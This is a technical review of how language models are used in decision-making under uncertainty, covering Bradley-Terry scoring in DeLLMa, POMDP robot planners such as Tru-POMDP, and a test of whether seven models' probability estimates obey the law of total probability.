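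The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into scores. In the form used in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), where language models compare research proposals, each item $i$ has a positive strength $s_i$, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a judge compares three items, 15 times for each pair:

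| Comparison | Result | Probability with strengths 4, 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 10 of 15 | 4/(4+2) = 0.67 |
| B against C | B wins 10 of 15 | 2/(2+1) = 0.67 |
| A against C | A wins 12 of 15 | 4/(4+1) = 0.80 |

Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 match all three results exactly. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would match them too, because only the ratios matter. Researchers often use the logarithms of the strengths, here 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so that the probabilities depend on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change those differences, so *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes the constant by making the scores add up to zero.

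Averaging strengths instead of their logarithms can change a decision. An action that gets A's score under one hypothesis and C's under another has an average strength of 2.5, which beats an action that gets B's score of 2 under both. With logarithms, the two actions tie at 0.69. Liu and colleagues do not specify which form they average.

### Linking the batches

Suppose the model ranks A and B in one batch and C and D in another. The rankings give information about the gap between A and B and the gap between C and D. They don't determine whether A is better than C, because adding any constant to the log scores of both C and D would fit the rankings equally well. If B also appears in the second batch, comparing it with C and D puts all four scores on the same scale.

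DeLLMa therefore carries 8 of the 32 cells in each batch over to the next for the farm problems, and 16 for stocks. When Liu and colleagues increased the overlap from zero to 75%, accuracy rose roughly linearly.

The link works only if the model applies the same standard to a shared cell in both batches. If it treats drought as much more serious in one batch than in the next, the shared cells join two different scales. Shuffling helps because it assigns cells to batches at random, so a harsher batch should not penalize one action more than the other on average. But it often puts the two cells for one hypothesis in different batches, so an offset that affects only one batch may not cancel between them.

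A model's preference can also depend on the order in which it sees the items. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that this makes fitting a Bradley-Terry model directly to raw preferences problematic. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) has a language model choose between simulated emergency-department set-ups, and includes a term for presentation order in the fitted statistical model. DeLLMa again relies on shuffling to deal with order effects.

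*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains that the usual fitting method assumes the comparisons are independent. DeLLMa's 496 comparisons all come from one ranking, so a state-action pair that the model wrongly ranks first wins all 31 of its comparisons.

A more serious problem is that the comparisons within a ranking never contradict each other. In the three-item example, A's five losses to B showed how close the two were. If A had won every comparison, its best-fitting strength would have been infinite. The top cell of a single batch does win every comparison. DeLLMa's scores can stay finite if overlapping batches disagree often enough or if the software limits them, but Liu and colleagues do not describe any such limit. The sizes of the gaps between scores then depend on the evaluator's inconsistency or on a technical setting. A perfectly reliable evaluator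 would provide the right order but no information about the gaps.

### Strength of preference and money

The farmer wants money, and expected revenue depends on how large the gaps are. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows what can go wrong with a small investment problem. Stock A always earns 0.9. Stock B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, so its expected profit is only 0.6.

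A flawless evaluator would rank the three outcomes in the order 1, 0.9, 0. If the fitted scores were evenly spaced at 1, 0.5 and 0, stock A would get 0.5 and stock B would get 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the investor would buy B. The ranking is correct, but the even spacing makes B's small gain over A count as much as its large loss. Deng and colleagues gave the problem to DeLLMa and several other methods, and all of them did poorly. They do not trace the cause for DeLLMa, so uneven gaps are only one possible explanation.

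A similar case among the farm problems is a choice between apples and grapefruit. By the figures in the prompt, apples bring in 19,000 pounds × $0.244 = $4,636 per acre and grapefruit about $11,100. GPT-4 chose grapefruit when asked directly, but DeLLMa chose apples. Apples earned more the following year, so Liu and colleagues count DeLLMa's choice as a success.

The ranking behind that success is strange. The model's top-ranked cell was apples under a hypothesis in which the apple price rises, the apple yield stays the same, and the price and yield of grapefruit both rise. Apple prices would have to more than double to match last year's grapefruit revenue. The model's explanation was that apples had "a stable yield and a potential for price increase". It seems to have compared the changes and ignored the starting amounts. On the figures it had, grapefruit was the better choice, and DeLLMa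 got the right answer through reasoning that would often lose money.

The model's explanation also gives "very likely" continued drought as a reason to favour this cell. The ranking prompt repeats the model's own likelihoods, but a conditional score should ignore them because the sampling already accounts for them. If every action received the same bonus under a likely hypothesis, the bonus would cancel out. But the explanation also cites the likelihoods of a higher apple price and an unchanged apple yield. A bonus for those would go only to apples, making it an interaction error.

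This part of the task may not need a language model's judgment. Liu and colleagues define the value of planting a fruit as its price times its yield, and each hypothesis includes a change in both. If the model attached percentages to "increase" and "decrease", a program could calculate the dollar value of every cell.

### Seven fruits, seven stocks

The farm test uses a report from September 2021 and checks each choice against prices and yields from the following year. Liu and colleagues formed every set of two or more from seven fruits, which gives 120 problems. The stock test also has 120 problems, drawn from seven ticker symbols that include Nvidia, GameStop and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The model receives 24 months of prices and chooses one stock to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December.

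With 64 hypotheses per action, DeLLMa found the best option in 73.3% of the farm problems and 64.2% of the stock problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered the same questions directly and scored 33.3% and 35.0%. DeLLMa with GPT-4 also beat GPT-4 alone, whether GPT-4 answered directly, took a majority vote over several answers, or reasoned through the unknown factors before deciding. DeLLMa cost 9 to 37 cents per problem, compared with 21 cents for o1-preview.

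Random choice would be right in about 30% of such problems, so o1-preview did hardly better than chance. But the 120 problems are much weaker evidence than 120 separate decisions, because the right answers all follow from one ordering of seven fruits in one year. An adviser who knew the true order but swapped the best two fruits would fail whenever both were on offer, which happens in 32 of the 120 problems. That single mistake would lower the adviser's score from 100% to 73.3%, the same as DeLLMa's. DeLLMa may not have kept to a fixed order, but a few judgments about particular fruits could still explain large differences between methods.

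The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that models tested on past events may have seen the outcomes in training. The version of GPT-4 in the farm test dates from November 2023, after the 2022 harvest. Exposure to the outcomes could have raised its scores, but it does not explain DeLLMa's lead over asking the same model directly. The stock test avoids this problem for GPT-4 because it covers December 2023, after the model's release.

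The stock test has a different weakness in that it covers a single month. A method that happened to favour that month's winners would look skilful on all 120 problems. By comparison, *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tests monthly rankings of investment factors over three 12-month periods and still calls its positive result underpowered.

On stocks, Top1 did better than Pairs, even though Top1 discards most of each ranking. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model could pick a plausible best option but made up the order of the rest. Pairs did slightly better on the farm problems, so the lower ranks there probably contained some real information.

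### Which step did the work

Liu and colleagues tested the forecasts by changing them and running the farm problems again, with 16 hypotheses per action.

| Forecasts | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| All values equally likely | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor removed | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Redundant or irrelevant factors added | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

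GPT-4 got two fewer of the 120 problems right when equal probabilities replaced its own, which suggests that its performance depended mostly on how it ranked the cells. Claude 3 got ten fewer right, so its forecasts may have mattered more. Liu and colleagues do not say whether the ranking prompt still displayed the original likelihoods in the equal-probability version. If it did, the forecasts could have influenced the rankings even though the sampling ignored them. Liu and colleagues also did not test the opposite change, keeping the forecasts and replacing the rankings with a simple formula.

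Liu and colleagues also checked the forecasts against what happened. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, was 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3. These errors are small, but there were few outcomes to check. When they replaced the true outcomes with random ones, GPT-4's error averaged 0.135, with a standard deviation of 0.092. Its real error was less than one standard deviation lower, which is only weak evidence that GPT-4 could predict the farm outcomes.

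They also report an error of 0.333 for forecasts that treat all values as equally likely. That figure is hard to interpret because giving each of three values a probability of one third is perfectly calibrated if exactly one of them comes true.

To check the rankings, the researchers and five volunteers judged 412 pairs of cells. GPT-4 agreed with these annotators 68.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 65.7% and Claude 3 65.3%. The annotators agreed with one another 67.0% of the time. In the preprint, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had reported 77.5% agreement between annotators, who were all authors, and 65.3% to 70.4% for the models. The models fell clearly short of the human figure in the preprint but roughly match it in the published version, mainly because the human figure dropped.

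If people disagree about a third of the pairs, a model's agreement with them is weak evidence of its accuracy. Agreement also predicted decision quality poorly. Claude 3 was three points behind GPT-4 in agreement, but 19 points behind in choosing the right fruit with 16 hypotheses. Liu and colleagues also do not separate pairs that share a hypothesis from pairs with different hypotheses, and only the second kind tests whether the model applies one standard across hypotheses.

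The farm problems would allow a sharper test, because revenue from avocados depends on their price and yield. Two avocado cells with the same changes in both should rank about equally, whatever happens to apples. The match is not exact, because "increase" covers a range and the climate might imply a larger or smaller increase. Still, these cells are close to the pairs of equal merit that a consistency test needs. Liu and colleagues released the outputs of their main experiments with the paper, so another team could look for these cells without running a model.

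### Reruns and successors

GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and o1-preview are several generations old, and nobody appears to have repeated the farm and stock tests with a 2026 model. Deng and colleagues ran DeLLMa with Mistral-7B, a small open model, on a block-stacking task in which each move fails 20% of the time. On tasks that needed two moves, DeLLMa solved 59.5% and ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 51.4%. At four moves, DeLLMa solved 9.2% and step-by-step reasoning solved 27.6%, and at eight moves neither method solved any. But DeLLMa makes a single decision and receives no feedback, so Deng and colleagues had to treat each whole plan as one choice. Its failure on long plans is therefore weak evidence of how it handles one-off decisions like the farmer's.

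Newer models seem to hold steadier preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits scores to the pairwise choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, then uses those scores to predict choices left out of the fitting, with an average accuracy of 94.4%. But the choices were between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, so the result does not show that the models would rank actions consistently under competing hypotheses. As the investment example shows, a steadier ranking also does not guarantee that the differences between scores are the right size.

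*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) comes closer to DeLLMa's decision table. It gives a model medical cases and asks for both the probability of illness and a decision (ill, not ill, or defer). It then infers how bad the model considers each combination of decision and true condition. For example, a model that diagnoses illness whenever the probability is above 0.2, with no option to defer, treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. Unlike a ranking alone, the inferred losses show how much worse the model considers one outcome than another. The inference assumes that the model bases its decisions on the probabilities it states, because different probabilities would imply different losses. The paper varied how it asked for the probabilities and found no significant change in the results.

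Other successors to DeLLMa leave the model with a smaller part of the calculation. *DecisionFlow* (2025) still has a model infer how good each action is, but first has it set out the relevant facts and constraints in an explicit structure. *LEAP* (2026), which only makes forecasts, has the model assess one piece of evidence at a time and combines the assessments with a formula. DeLLMa instead has the model make a single verbal judgment for each value.

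In *LLM-SAA*, Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model supply only a probability distribution, such as one for how much customers would pay for a new product. A program then finds the best decision under that distribution. They report that this works well enough to be useful, especially when data are scarce. They also find that general measures of a distribution's accuracy can be a misleading guide to the quality of the decisions, which is another reason not to read much into DeLLMa's calibration error.

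*Bellman Language Models* (2026) also keeps the values in an explicit unit. One of its tasks is deciding what to do when a software test fails, which may mean a real fault or a test that fails at random. A language model can read the log to help judge which is more likely, while a solver compares the possible actions in dollars. A dollar is worth the same under both hypotheses, so the model does not have to keep its scores on one scale. However, someone has to know what each mistake costs, whereas DeLLMa's ranking step was meant for goals that are hard to express as a formula.

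## Robot planners in which an algorithm computes the values

A household robot can also choose between actions without scores from a language model. The model still generates the hypotheses, because it can predict where people tend to keep tea. A planning algorithm then simulates each action under those hypotheses and adds up the results using a single reward function, a rule fixed in advance that assigns points to each outcome and subtracts points for each action.

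### A belief made of weighted guesses

Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see the true state, and "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a POMDP by seven components. The first three are lists of the possible states of the world, the actions, and the observations the agent might make. A transition model gives the probability of each new state after each action, and an observation model gives the probability of each observation in each state. The last two components are the reward function and the agent's initial belief.

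A belief assigns a probability to each possible state. A kitchen can be arranged in too many ways to list, so the planner keeps a small number of specific guesses, called particles, and gives each a probability, called its weight. Each particle is a hypothesis in the sense used so far.

After each action, the planner applies that action to every particle, so if the robot has opened a drawer, the drawer is open in all of them. It then compares each particle with what the robot sees and lowers the weight of those that predicted something else. Tang and colleagues assume that the robot sees perfectly, so the planner removes any particle that predicted the wrong thing.

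### From a vague instruction to particles

Tru-POMDP is a planner for robots that fetch and tidy things based on vague instructions. In one example, a person about to host a housewarming party wants the snacks to be clearly visible. The robot does not know which objects the person has in mind or where all of them are.

The language model builds a "tree of hypotheses" with three levels. It suggests up to three sets of objects that could satisfy the instruction, then a destination for each object. For each object the robot cannot see, the model also suggests up to three closed places where the object might be. Every path through the tree becomes a particle, weighted by the product of the model's confidence scores along that path. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

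Suppose the instruction is to get things ready for a hot drink:

| Hypothesis | Confidence scores multiplied | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tea wanted, tea in the pantry | 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Tea wanted, tea in the drawer | 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Coffee wanted, coffee in the pantry | 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Coffee wanted, coffee in the fridge | 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.16 |

The robot opens the pantry and finds neither. This removes the first and third hypotheses and leaves a total weight of 0.28. The ordinary rule of probability would scale the survivors up to 0.43 and 0.57. Tru-POMDP carries on with the survivors if their total is at least 0.3. Below that, it asks the model for new hypotheses, tells it everything the robot has done and seen, and combines the two sets:

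$$b_{\text{new}} = b_{\text{surviving}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{model}}$$

where $w$ is the surviving weight. Here the old hypotheses keep 0.12 and 0.16, and the new ones share the remaining 0.72. The rule treats a run of wrong guesses as a sign that the list was incomplete, which seems sensible. But if the tea really is in the drawer, that hypothesis still has a weight of only 0.12 after two of its rivals have failed, unless the model proposes it again.

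Looking in cupboards also can't reveal what the person wants. The comparison covers only visible objects, so two particles with the same arrangement but different goals are either both kept or both discarded. Information about the goal comes from the model's prompt, which lists the arrangements the robot has already tried without success.

### How the search values an action

In Tru-POMDP's reward function, opening, picking up or placing something costs 5 points, walking costs up to 27, and attempting something impossible costs 100. The robot earns 200 for each completed part of the goal and another 200 for finishing. The value of an action $a$ under belief $b$ is then

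$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a) + \sum_z P(z \mid b,a)\,V(b_{a,z})$$

The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the particles. The second covers future reward. For each observation $z$ that might follow, it multiplies the probability of seeing $z$ by the best value obtainable from the updated belief $b_{a,z}$.

Suppose the robot needs tea, which is in the pantry with probability 0.6 and otherwise in the drawer. The robot loses 20 points for opening the pantry, including the walk, and 10 for opening the drawer. If the tea isn't in the first place it tries, it loses another 20 for going to the other and opening it. If the rest of the job is the same in both cases, only these losses matter. The robot loses 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 28 points on average if it starts with the pantry, and 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22 if it starts with the drawer. It should try the drawer first, although the tea is more likely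 to be in the pantry.

A real task has too many possible sequences of actions and observations to calculate. Tru-POMDP builds on an existing search algorithm, DESPOT, which samples 30 scenarios from the belief and looks up to 20 steps ahead. Where the search stops, a simple program estimates the remaining value by simulating up to 10 further steps. OpenAI's o1 wrote this program in advance, so the search makes no calls to a language model.

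### Tests in simulated homes

Tang and colleagues tested the planner on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, which had up to 40 places to put things, of which up to 29 were closed. Easy tasks needed two objects, medium tasks three and hard tasks four to eight. The robot had 25 to 35 steps, depending on difficulty, and 10 minutes of planning time. All the planners used GPT-4.1.

The simplest competitors were ReAct, in which the model alternates between written reasoning and single actions, and Reflexion, which also has the model review repeated failures. Both succeeded in fewer than 20% of tasks with three or more unknown objects. A fuller description of the task in the prompt raised their success rate to around 40%. Tru-POMDP did consistently better than all of these and used the least text from the language model. It also beat LLM-MCTS, a tree search that consults the model during its simulations,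 but LLM-MCTS timed out on every task, so that comparison shows only a difference in speed.

Tang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. Planning for only the likeliest hypothesis made performance much worse. Asking for all the hypotheses in a single call, without the three levels, was worse still. Generating a new belief at every step took up to three times as long and hurt performance on hard tasks.

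The version that performed worst kept the weighted hypotheses but replaced the search with GPT-4.1, which read the belief and picked the next action. Its poor performance is good evidence that the model had trouble turning a belief into a decision. It doesn't show how well the model would have scored the cells of a decision table, because GPT-4.1 only had to name an action.

Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*, made a simpler comparison in 150 simulated homes. A language model estimated the probability that each container held the missing object, and a program combined these estimates with walking distances, much as in the tea example. The robot travelled up to 11.8% less this way than when the model chose where to look next. The calculation still helped slightly, even though the task involved little planning beyond the order of the search.

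Tru-POMDP did worse than ReAct in an outside test. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) adapted Tru-POMDP to seven longer household tasks and ran it with a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Tru-POMDP succeeded in 33% of 450 episodes, while ReAct succeeded in 45%. The comparison was not entirely fair to Tru-POMDP, since it worked from text descriptions while ReAct received camera images. Muriki and colleagues also rewrote Tru-POMDP's search and extended it to new kinds of action, so some of the failures may come from the adaptation. Even so, its large advantage over ReAct in the original kitchens may not hold for other tasks and newer models.

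### Errors that remain

The language model in Tru-POMDP gives no conditional scores, so it cannot introduce offset, scale or interaction errors through them. Walking across the kitchen carries the same penalty whether the tea is in the pantry or the drawer. The search can still make errors, because it samples only some scenarios and uses a simple program to estimate what happens later. If that program handles one kind of arrangement poorly, the search will undervalue actions that lead to it.

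A hand-written reward can also treat hypotheses unequally. If each object put in its place counts as one part of the goal, completing a two-object goal earns 600 points and completing a four-object goal earns 1,000. A robot that assigns both goals equal probability then has more to gain by working on the four-object goal, for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. When Tang and colleagues measured performance, they dropped the partial rewards and gave 1,000 points for any completed task, which avoids this problem.

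Wrong weights are a more common danger. In the tea example, the robot should start with the drawer unless the probability of the pantry is above 0.75. If the model assigns the pantry 0.8 when the correct probability is 0.6, the robot starts there and loses 28 points on average instead of 22. An overconfident model can therefore distort the choice in Tru-POMDP, just as a scale error would elsewhere. But weights are easier to check, because a researcher can count how often the tea is in the pantry, and the robot corrects a bad guess when it opens the door.

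The true hypothesis may also be missing. With 29 closed places and three guesses per object, most places have no weight until the robot has ruled out enough of the others. The prompt also limits each set to four objects, although hard tasks can need eight, so the robot would have to complete the largest tasks in stages. In Muriki and colleagues' test, 17.8% of Tru-POMDP's episodes had a failure labelled "No Hypotheses". Tru-POMDP also left objects unplaced in 30.4% of episodes, while ReAct did so in 12.9%.

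New hypotheses about objects do not help if the transition model is wrong. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) tested language-model planners on a simulated robot arm. When the arm moved as commanded, the best earlier planner succeeded every time with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With a constant error added to each movement, it succeeded only 6% of the time. A POMDP planner that also assumed the arm moved as commanded would find that every particle had predicted the wrong position. It could replace all its hypotheses about where objects are without discovering the error in the arm's movement.

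### The Belief-State Engine

Tru-POMDP gets its probabilities from a language model and has an algorithm choose the action. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) does nearly the reverse. A program with a complete transition and observation model calculates the exact probability of each state. The language model then picks an action given only these probabilities and a fixed description of the task, without the history of actions and observations.

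They tested this on a standard problem in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After one sound, the expected value of opening the likelier door is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so the agent should listen again. Two versions of GPT-4o without the engine opened a door straight away in all 40 episodes and survived 32. One received only the latest observation, and the other kept a running belief in words. With the engine, GPT-4o listened 1.45 more times on average and survived 38 episodes.

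The calculated probabilities seem to have made the model more careful, but the size of the gain is uncertain. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same configuration for another experiment, it succeeded in 21 of 25 episodes (84%), hardly better than the 80% without the engine. On a larger task about breaking into a computer network, the differences in average reward were too small to distinguish from chance. They also didn't run the standard POMDP planners they had intended as baselines.

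An agent with an exact belief must still choose how far ahead to look. Under the study's system prompt, the model is meant to maximise its expected immediate reward, which means opening a door once its probability of being safe exceeds 90%. Two matching sounds raise that probability to 97%. But opening then is worth 6.7 points, whereas listening once more before deciding is worth about 7.2, even with the study's 5% discount for each step of delay. A search like Tru-POMDP's would include that benefit.

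### When nobody can write down the model

The algorithm needs someone to specify the actions, what they do and how much the results are worth. This is manageable in Tru-POMDP's kitchens because the robot only moves objects, and success means that the right ones end up in the right places. PCE's robots can ask a partner for help, which is harder to include because the designer would need probabilities for whether the partner replies, how long the reply takes and whether it is correct. If the designer invents these numbers, the search will calculate precisely from guesses that may be no better than a language model's direct score.

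*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes how a language model can help learn the transition, observation and reward models from records of past behaviour. The planner then uses the same learned reward function under every hypothesis. But this method requires relevant records, and an assistant deciding how to tell a client about a mistake may have none.

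Direct judgment has an advantage in such cases because a language model can assess an unanticipated action under an unanticipated hypothesis, given an ordinary description of both. It can also investigate when its assumptions are wrong. Fang and Ke had a model plan small experiments before attempting the task, such as moving the faulty arm to several positions and noting where it ended up. This raised success from 6% to 80% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 12% to 22% with GPT-4o. The model chose actions without scoring them, so these results support using its judgment but don't show that its scores would be consistent across hypotheses.

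A designer could combine the two methods by calculating the walking costs and asking the model only to rate how much the person would like the result. The planner would then need an exchange rate, like PCE's $\lambda$, to convert a rating such as 4 out of 5 into points of walking cost. Exaggerated ratings would distort the choice here too.

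## A test of whether seven models' probabilities agree across hypotheses

A planner that compares actions under several hypotheses needs a language model to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a robot is to find the tea in time if it is in the drawer. Usually nobody knows the right probabilities in advance, but a researcher can check whether the model's estimates agree with one another. In October 2026, Potash used the law of total probability to check this for seven models.

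The idea comes from a proposal by LawZero, an AI safety organisation, for an AI that only estimates probabilities and takes no actions. LawZero's training method would penalise probabilities that contradict one another. Potash wanted to know how consistent ordinary models' probabilities are without such training.

### Two routes to one probability

One of the test's questions is about a textile plant that may close by the end of the year. A newspaper, the Vigoum Gazette, reports that it will stay open. Given all the records in the prompt, the Gazette is a careful source with probability 0.258 and a careless one with probability 0.742. If it is careful, the plant will close with probability 0.114. If it is careless, the probability is 0.374. The overall probability of closure is therefore

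$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

Suppose a model gets all four of these numbers right but answers 0.40 when asked directly whether the plant will close. A clothing firm that would look for another supplier at any risk above 0.35 should look for one if it asks the model directly, but keep its current supplier if it calculates the risk from the two hypotheses. Splitting the question another way, such as by whether a different newspaper is careful, could produce a third answer. A planner with such a model might choose a different action merely because it used a different set of hypotheses.

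The law constrains only the weighted total, so a model can pass the test even if its individual estimates are wrong. In the scissors example, the correct estimates were 0.9 for the kitchen and 0.5 for the study, which average 0.7 at even odds. A model that gave 0.8 and 0.6 would also pass, although its estimate is too low for the kitchen and too high for the study. These errors would not harm a planner that fills in the whole decision table, because such a planner uses only the total. They could mislead PCE, which compares single cells.

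### Residuals in log-odds

Potash asks for each probability in a separate call, so the model never sees its other answers. The plant example requires five calls: one for closure, one for each of the two hypotheses about the Gazette, and one for closure under each hypothesis. For the conditional probabilities, Potash asks the model to suppose it has learned from "a completely reliable check" that the hypothesis is true.

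The residual is the gap between the direct answer and the answer put together from the parts:

$$r = \operatorname{logit} \hat P(X) - \operatorname{logit} \sum_z \hat P(z)\,\hat P(X \mid z)$$

Here $X$ is the event, $z$ is a hypothesis, and hats mark the model's estimates. The logit, or log-odds, of a probability $p$ is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. It is about −0.41 for 0.40 and −0.81 for 0.307, so the residual in the example is about 0.41. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is about as large a change as going from 33% to 50%. For probabilities near one half, a residual of 0.1 is roughly 2.5 percentage points.

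The questions come in four families:

| Family | What the model reads | What the hypotheses are about |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Reports on a claim and each source's track record | Whether a source is careful |
| Diagnostic | An inspection log for a faulty machine | Which of three faults it has |
| Causal | A table of counts, such as battery tests | Which production line a battery came from |
| HoVer | Reports on the parts of a longer claim | Whether one part is true, or whether a source is careful |

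HoVer is an existing collection of claims that each combine several facts. Potash had language models break the claims into parts and replace the names with invented ones, so that no model could answer from memory. The causal questions always give exact numbers. The other families also have a version with phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful", which the model must turn into numbers. Every question has an exact correct answer, so Potash could measure accuracy as well as coherence.

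### Separating noise from persistent incoherence

A model might fail the test because its answers are unstable. To separate this from real inconsistency, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings: "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose one question produces residuals of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 in the three wordings, and another produces 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first set averages zero, so the model is erratic but does not lean towards either route. The second set averages 0.3 and barely moves, so the two routes really do lead to different answers. Potash writes the residual of question $i$ in wording $k$ as

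$$r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the persistent part and $e_{ik}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. An average over three wordings still contains noise with variance $\sigma^2/3$. Potash therefore squares each question's average residual, takes the mean over all questions, subtracts $\sigma^2/3$, and takes the square root. The result is the model's persistent residual (zero if the subtraction leaves a negative number).

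The wordings differ only in their opening words, and the model answered each one once, so the noise includes the ordinary randomness of a model's answers as well as any effect of wording. All the conditional questions used the same "reliable check" phrasing. If that phrasing distorts the answers, the distortion counts as persistent incoherence.

### Results for the seven models

All seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts, which cover 95 items. The mean residual comes from the 90 items outside the causal family, and the persistent residual and noise come from the smaller set with three wordings.

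| Model | Mean residual | Mean gap in percentage points | Persistent residual | Noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
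| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are the most coherent, and the difference between them could be due to chance. DeepSeek is almost exact on most questions and far off on a few. Its persistent residual is larger than its mean residual because the persistent measure squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight.

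A planner that uses expected value multiplies values by probabilities, so the gap in percentage points matters more for it than the gap in log-odds. Gemini and GLM tie at 0.26 in log-odds, but GLM's average gap is 4.9 percentage points and Gemini's is 3.5.

When the prompt gave every number, the models did well on the source and diagnostic questions, with no model's mean residual above 0.055. The largest residuals were 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, all on HoVer questions with verbal descriptions. Six of the seven models stayed between 0.04 and 0.11 on verbal diagnostic questions, so vague wording alone doesn't explain the large residuals. The HoVer questions also require the model to combine several linked claims.

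A designer can't remove the persistent part with a fixed correction. On average, Haiku's direct answers were higher than its combined answers and Gemini's were lower, but for most models the average difference was small compared with the variation between questions.

Direct answers tended to be less accurate when residuals were large. Within each model, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer was between 0.40 and 0.62. Some correlation is inevitable, because if two answers to the same question differ by 1 in log-odds, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.5 or more. Large residuals are still a useful warning, because they can be detected without knowing the correct answer.

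A small residual is much weaker evidence of accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the truth by 0.34 on average, about four times its mean residual. Part of that error is unavoidable, because no model can know exactly which number a word like "usually" stood for.

Working through the hypotheses did not generally improve accuracy either. The combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model. When the two answers differed widely, the combined answer was better 64% of the time for Gemini but 28% of the time for Haiku. A designer would have to test a particular model to know which of its answers to trust.

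Longer reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens (the units of text that a model writes while working out an answer), but they differ from the others in many other ways. Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same question within each model. The correlation between reasoning length and the size of the residual ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 and was indistinguishable from zero for every model.

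### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging repeated answers is the obvious remedy for an inconsistent model. If the noise in each answer is independent, the typical residual after averaging $n$ answers is

$$\sqrt{\text{persistent}^2 + \text{noise}^2/n}$$

GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but this formula gives them different prospects:

| Answers averaged | GLM 5.3 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
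|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

Averaging more answers keeps reducing GLM's residual because most of it is noise. Averaging soon stops helping with Gemini, whose persistent residual of 0.28 is the same in every answer. A planner that averages a hundred Gemini answers will get a very stable estimate, but the estimate will still depend on how the planner splits the question.

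The difference between these two models is less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% intervals for the persistent residual are 0 to 0.25 for GLM and 0.10 to 0.40 for Gemini, so the true values could be close. Potash had only 83 comparisons with three wordings, drawn from 57 items.

### Questions about imposing a treatment

The causal questions come closest to judging an action, because they ask what would happen if someone intervened. In one, a laboratory has tested 500 batteries. Of those that technicians charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. But the technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from the newer production line, which last longer anyway. To find what slow charging would do for a battery picked at random, the model has to weight the two lines by their share of all the batteries:

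$$0.442 \times 0.204 + 0.558 \times 0.781 = 0.526$$

The seven models almost always passed. Only two answers were clearly off, both on the same item. DeepSeek gave 0.6735 instead of the correct 0.605, and GLM gave 0.375 instead of 0.275. Both models reported the rate among batteries that happened to receive the treatment, although they had answered all the component questions correctly.

These results are encouraging but are weak evidence about planning. There were only five causal items. Each included a complete table of counts, so the model just had to choose the right calculation, whereas an agent deciding whether to message a colleague has no such table.

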